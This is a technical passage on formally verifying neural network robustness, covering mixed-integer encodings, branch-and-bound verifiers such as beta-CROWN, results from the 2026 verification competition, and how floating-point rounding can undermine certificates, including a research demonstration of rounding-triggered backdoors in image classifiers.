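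Exact verification is difficult because $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ on and off patterns. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex have 300 units each, which allows up to about $10^{90}$ patterns. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and then repairs the violations. It splits the problem into an on case and an off case only when repairs fail, and many units never needed this split.

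### A 0/1 variable for each undecided unit

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the same problem for a general-purpose solver. Each undecided unit, with input $z$ and output $h$, gets a switch $s$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,s,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-s).$$

The constraints force $h=0$ when $s=0$ and $h=z$ when $s=1$. Everything else in the network is linear. The solver searches for an allowed input with a negative margin. If it finds one, that input is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the image is robust.

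Letting $s$ take any value from 0 to 1 brings back the relaxation, with the chord as the upper limit on $h$. One more small network shows what the whole numbers add. Increase the coefficient of $b$ in the original network from 0.1 to 3:

$$g(a,b) = 1 - 0.5a + 3b - 4\max(0,\; a+b-0.1).$$

With a budget of 0.2, the lowest margin is 0.3, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3, at $(0.2, -0.2)$. There the relaxed solution has $s=0.5$ and an output of 0.15 from a unit that is actually off. Requiring $s$ to be 0 or 1 leaves two cases. The margin is $1-0.5a+3b$ when $s=0$ and $1.4-4.5a-b$ when $s=1$. Both are at least 0.3 on the entire square, so the network is robust.

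Tight limits $l$ and $u$ make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with intervals, then use a slower linear program only for units that remain undecided. For one MNIST network, computing the limits and running the search took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric limit, the larger of the two in absolute value, the average rose to 77 minutes.

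Verification time also depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. Of two convolutional networks, each with 4,804 ReLU units, the one trained on a certified bound averaged 121 undecided units and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the one trained with PGD averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

### Exact error compared with attacks and certificates

These experiments produced exact robustness figures for complete MNIST test sets. The table shows the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or under some perturbation within the maximum-norm budget. PGD gives a lower bound on this share, and certificates give an upper bound. The exact column shows a range where the solver ran out of time on some images. All figures are from the late 2010s.

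| Network and training | Budget | PGD | Exact | Earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
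| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified bound | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified bound | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

PGD was closer to the truth than the earlier certificate in every row except the last, where the exact range is too wide to tell which was closer. But on the four convolutional MNIST networks, PGD's error grew from 0.3 points at a budget of 0.1 to 9.8 points at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

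Certificates did much worse on networks that were not trained for certification. On small MNIST networks, the best certified maximum-norm radius was less than half the true radius. The solver also ran out of time on a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained with a different kind of certificate. About 298 of its units were undecided on average, and the solver had only narrowed the robust error to between 14.36% and 30.81%.

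### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer solver already works by dividing cases and bounding each one. Verifiers designed for neural networks do the same with much faster bounds. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. If it finds an adversarial example, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin by linear relaxation. If it is positive, the image is robust.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit and make two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off.
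4. Bound each branch separately, discard it if its bound is positive, and divide it again if not.

Splitting an undecided ReLU unit into its active and inactive cases removes one approximation and often tightens the bounds on later units. Once every unit in a branch is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear there, and a linear program gives an exact answer for the branch. When the network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, splitting the input region can work better than splitting units.

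Each branch also restricts the input, since a unit can be on only where $z \ge 0$. Ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of this restriction, so earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each branch, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) includes the restriction in the bound through a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. For every input in the on branch, $g - \beta z \le g$, so the minimum of $g - \beta z$ over the whole ball is a valid lower bound for the branch. For the off branch, $g + \beta z$ gives a lower bound in the same way.

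In the network whose margin is lowest at $a+b=0.1$, splitting the unit without this term gives bounds of −0.3 for the off branch and −0.7 for the on branch, so neither is settled. With $\beta=2$, both bounds are exactly 0.3. As with the slopes $\alpha$, any permitted $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent is used to tighten it. Graphics processors can bound many branches at once, and Wang and colleagues report that their verifier runs up to a thousand times as fast as those based on linear programs.

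### The verification competition in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The 2025 competition had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives results for 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track.

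α,β-CROWN won. It combines the two methods above with other ways of tightening the bounds. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Problems | Parameters per network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% |
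| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 200 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 100% |

Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them in under two minutes each.

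The percentages are shares of selected test images, not of all of them. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer problems exclude images that basic CROWN could certify, and the transformer problems also exclude most images that PGD could attack. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are the smallest image networks in the table and their perturbation budget is only 1/255, but their attention layers multiply and normalise values, which makes them hard to bound with linear functions. Some problems for the larger VGG-16 network allow changes to only one pixel.

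An entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much branching adds. It runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. On a machine without a graphics processor, it solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved robustness for 127 images, while SuperSimple proved it for none.

Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 problems solved. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

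The scoring accepts a claim of robustness unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some scores are hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer images as robust and received full marks, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The easy counterexamples had already been removed, so a false answer could easily have gone unnoticed. SobolBox, which searches sampled points and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, also received full marks on two problem sets. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound.

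Two problem sets test for false proofs directly. One encodes random 3-SAT formulas with known answers as ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. The other set contains counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. α,β-CROWN solved 98% of its 60 problems but gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave eight. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that others can check.

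Exact verification is also a bottleneck for networks trained to be certifiable. One of the proposers ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
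| 8/255 | Seven layers, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy but may still be more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower one. At 8/255, few images timed out, so more computing time would raise certified accuracy by less than two points. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in 2024 kept 71.1% accuracy under attack at this budget, about twice the certified accuracy here. Better verifiers alone can't close that gap, because the networks tested here are vulnerable on most of the images that weren't certified.

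### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume the network computes with real numbers. A computer rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while evaluating $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ the same way gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order may vary from one run to the next.

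Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish verifying the real-number network from verifying the program that people run. If a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, its interval is guaranteed to contain the exact result. The interval also contains the program's result if the program adds in the same order and at the same precision as the verifier. Szász and colleagues proved that if the program may add in any order, then for some sums the interval misses a result that the program can produce. Sorting the numbers by size first does not solve the problem.

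They turned this into an attack by adding a neuron to an MNIST network that computes sums like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and one possible value activates a hidden part of the network that changes the predictions. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them ten at a time.

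They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All eight passed on the easiest of the three networks that react to the order of addition, where the verifier's ordinary order produces an interval wide enough to include the harmful value. All eight failed on the hardest of the three and on the network that reacts to precision. The hardest order-sensitive network never showed the harmful behavior in the eight software and hardware settings they tried, so the failure on that network concerns a possible order of addition, not one they observed.

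These networks were deliberately given enormous weights, so the results don't suggest that certificates for ordinary networks are often wrong. An ordinary network's certificate may be wrong mainly when the certified margin is close to zero. If rounding can change each logit by at most $\tau$, a certificate with a margin above $2\tau$ still holds.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact range of a sum over all orders of addition is NP-hard, but a cruder limit is easy to compute. In 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most about $(n-1)\,2^{-53}$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. Widening every interval by this amount would cover all orders at that precision, and the huge weights in the backdoored networks would make the intervals wide enough to include the harmful values. The wider intervals would also weaken the certificates,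 especially in deep networks. Szász and colleagues instead expect practical verifiers to assume a fixed, known order and precision, and to follow both exactly.

*TAO* (2025) proposes a way to check neural network computations done by someone else. It allows results to differ between machines, within a tolerance set separately for each type of operation.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the perturbed input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.
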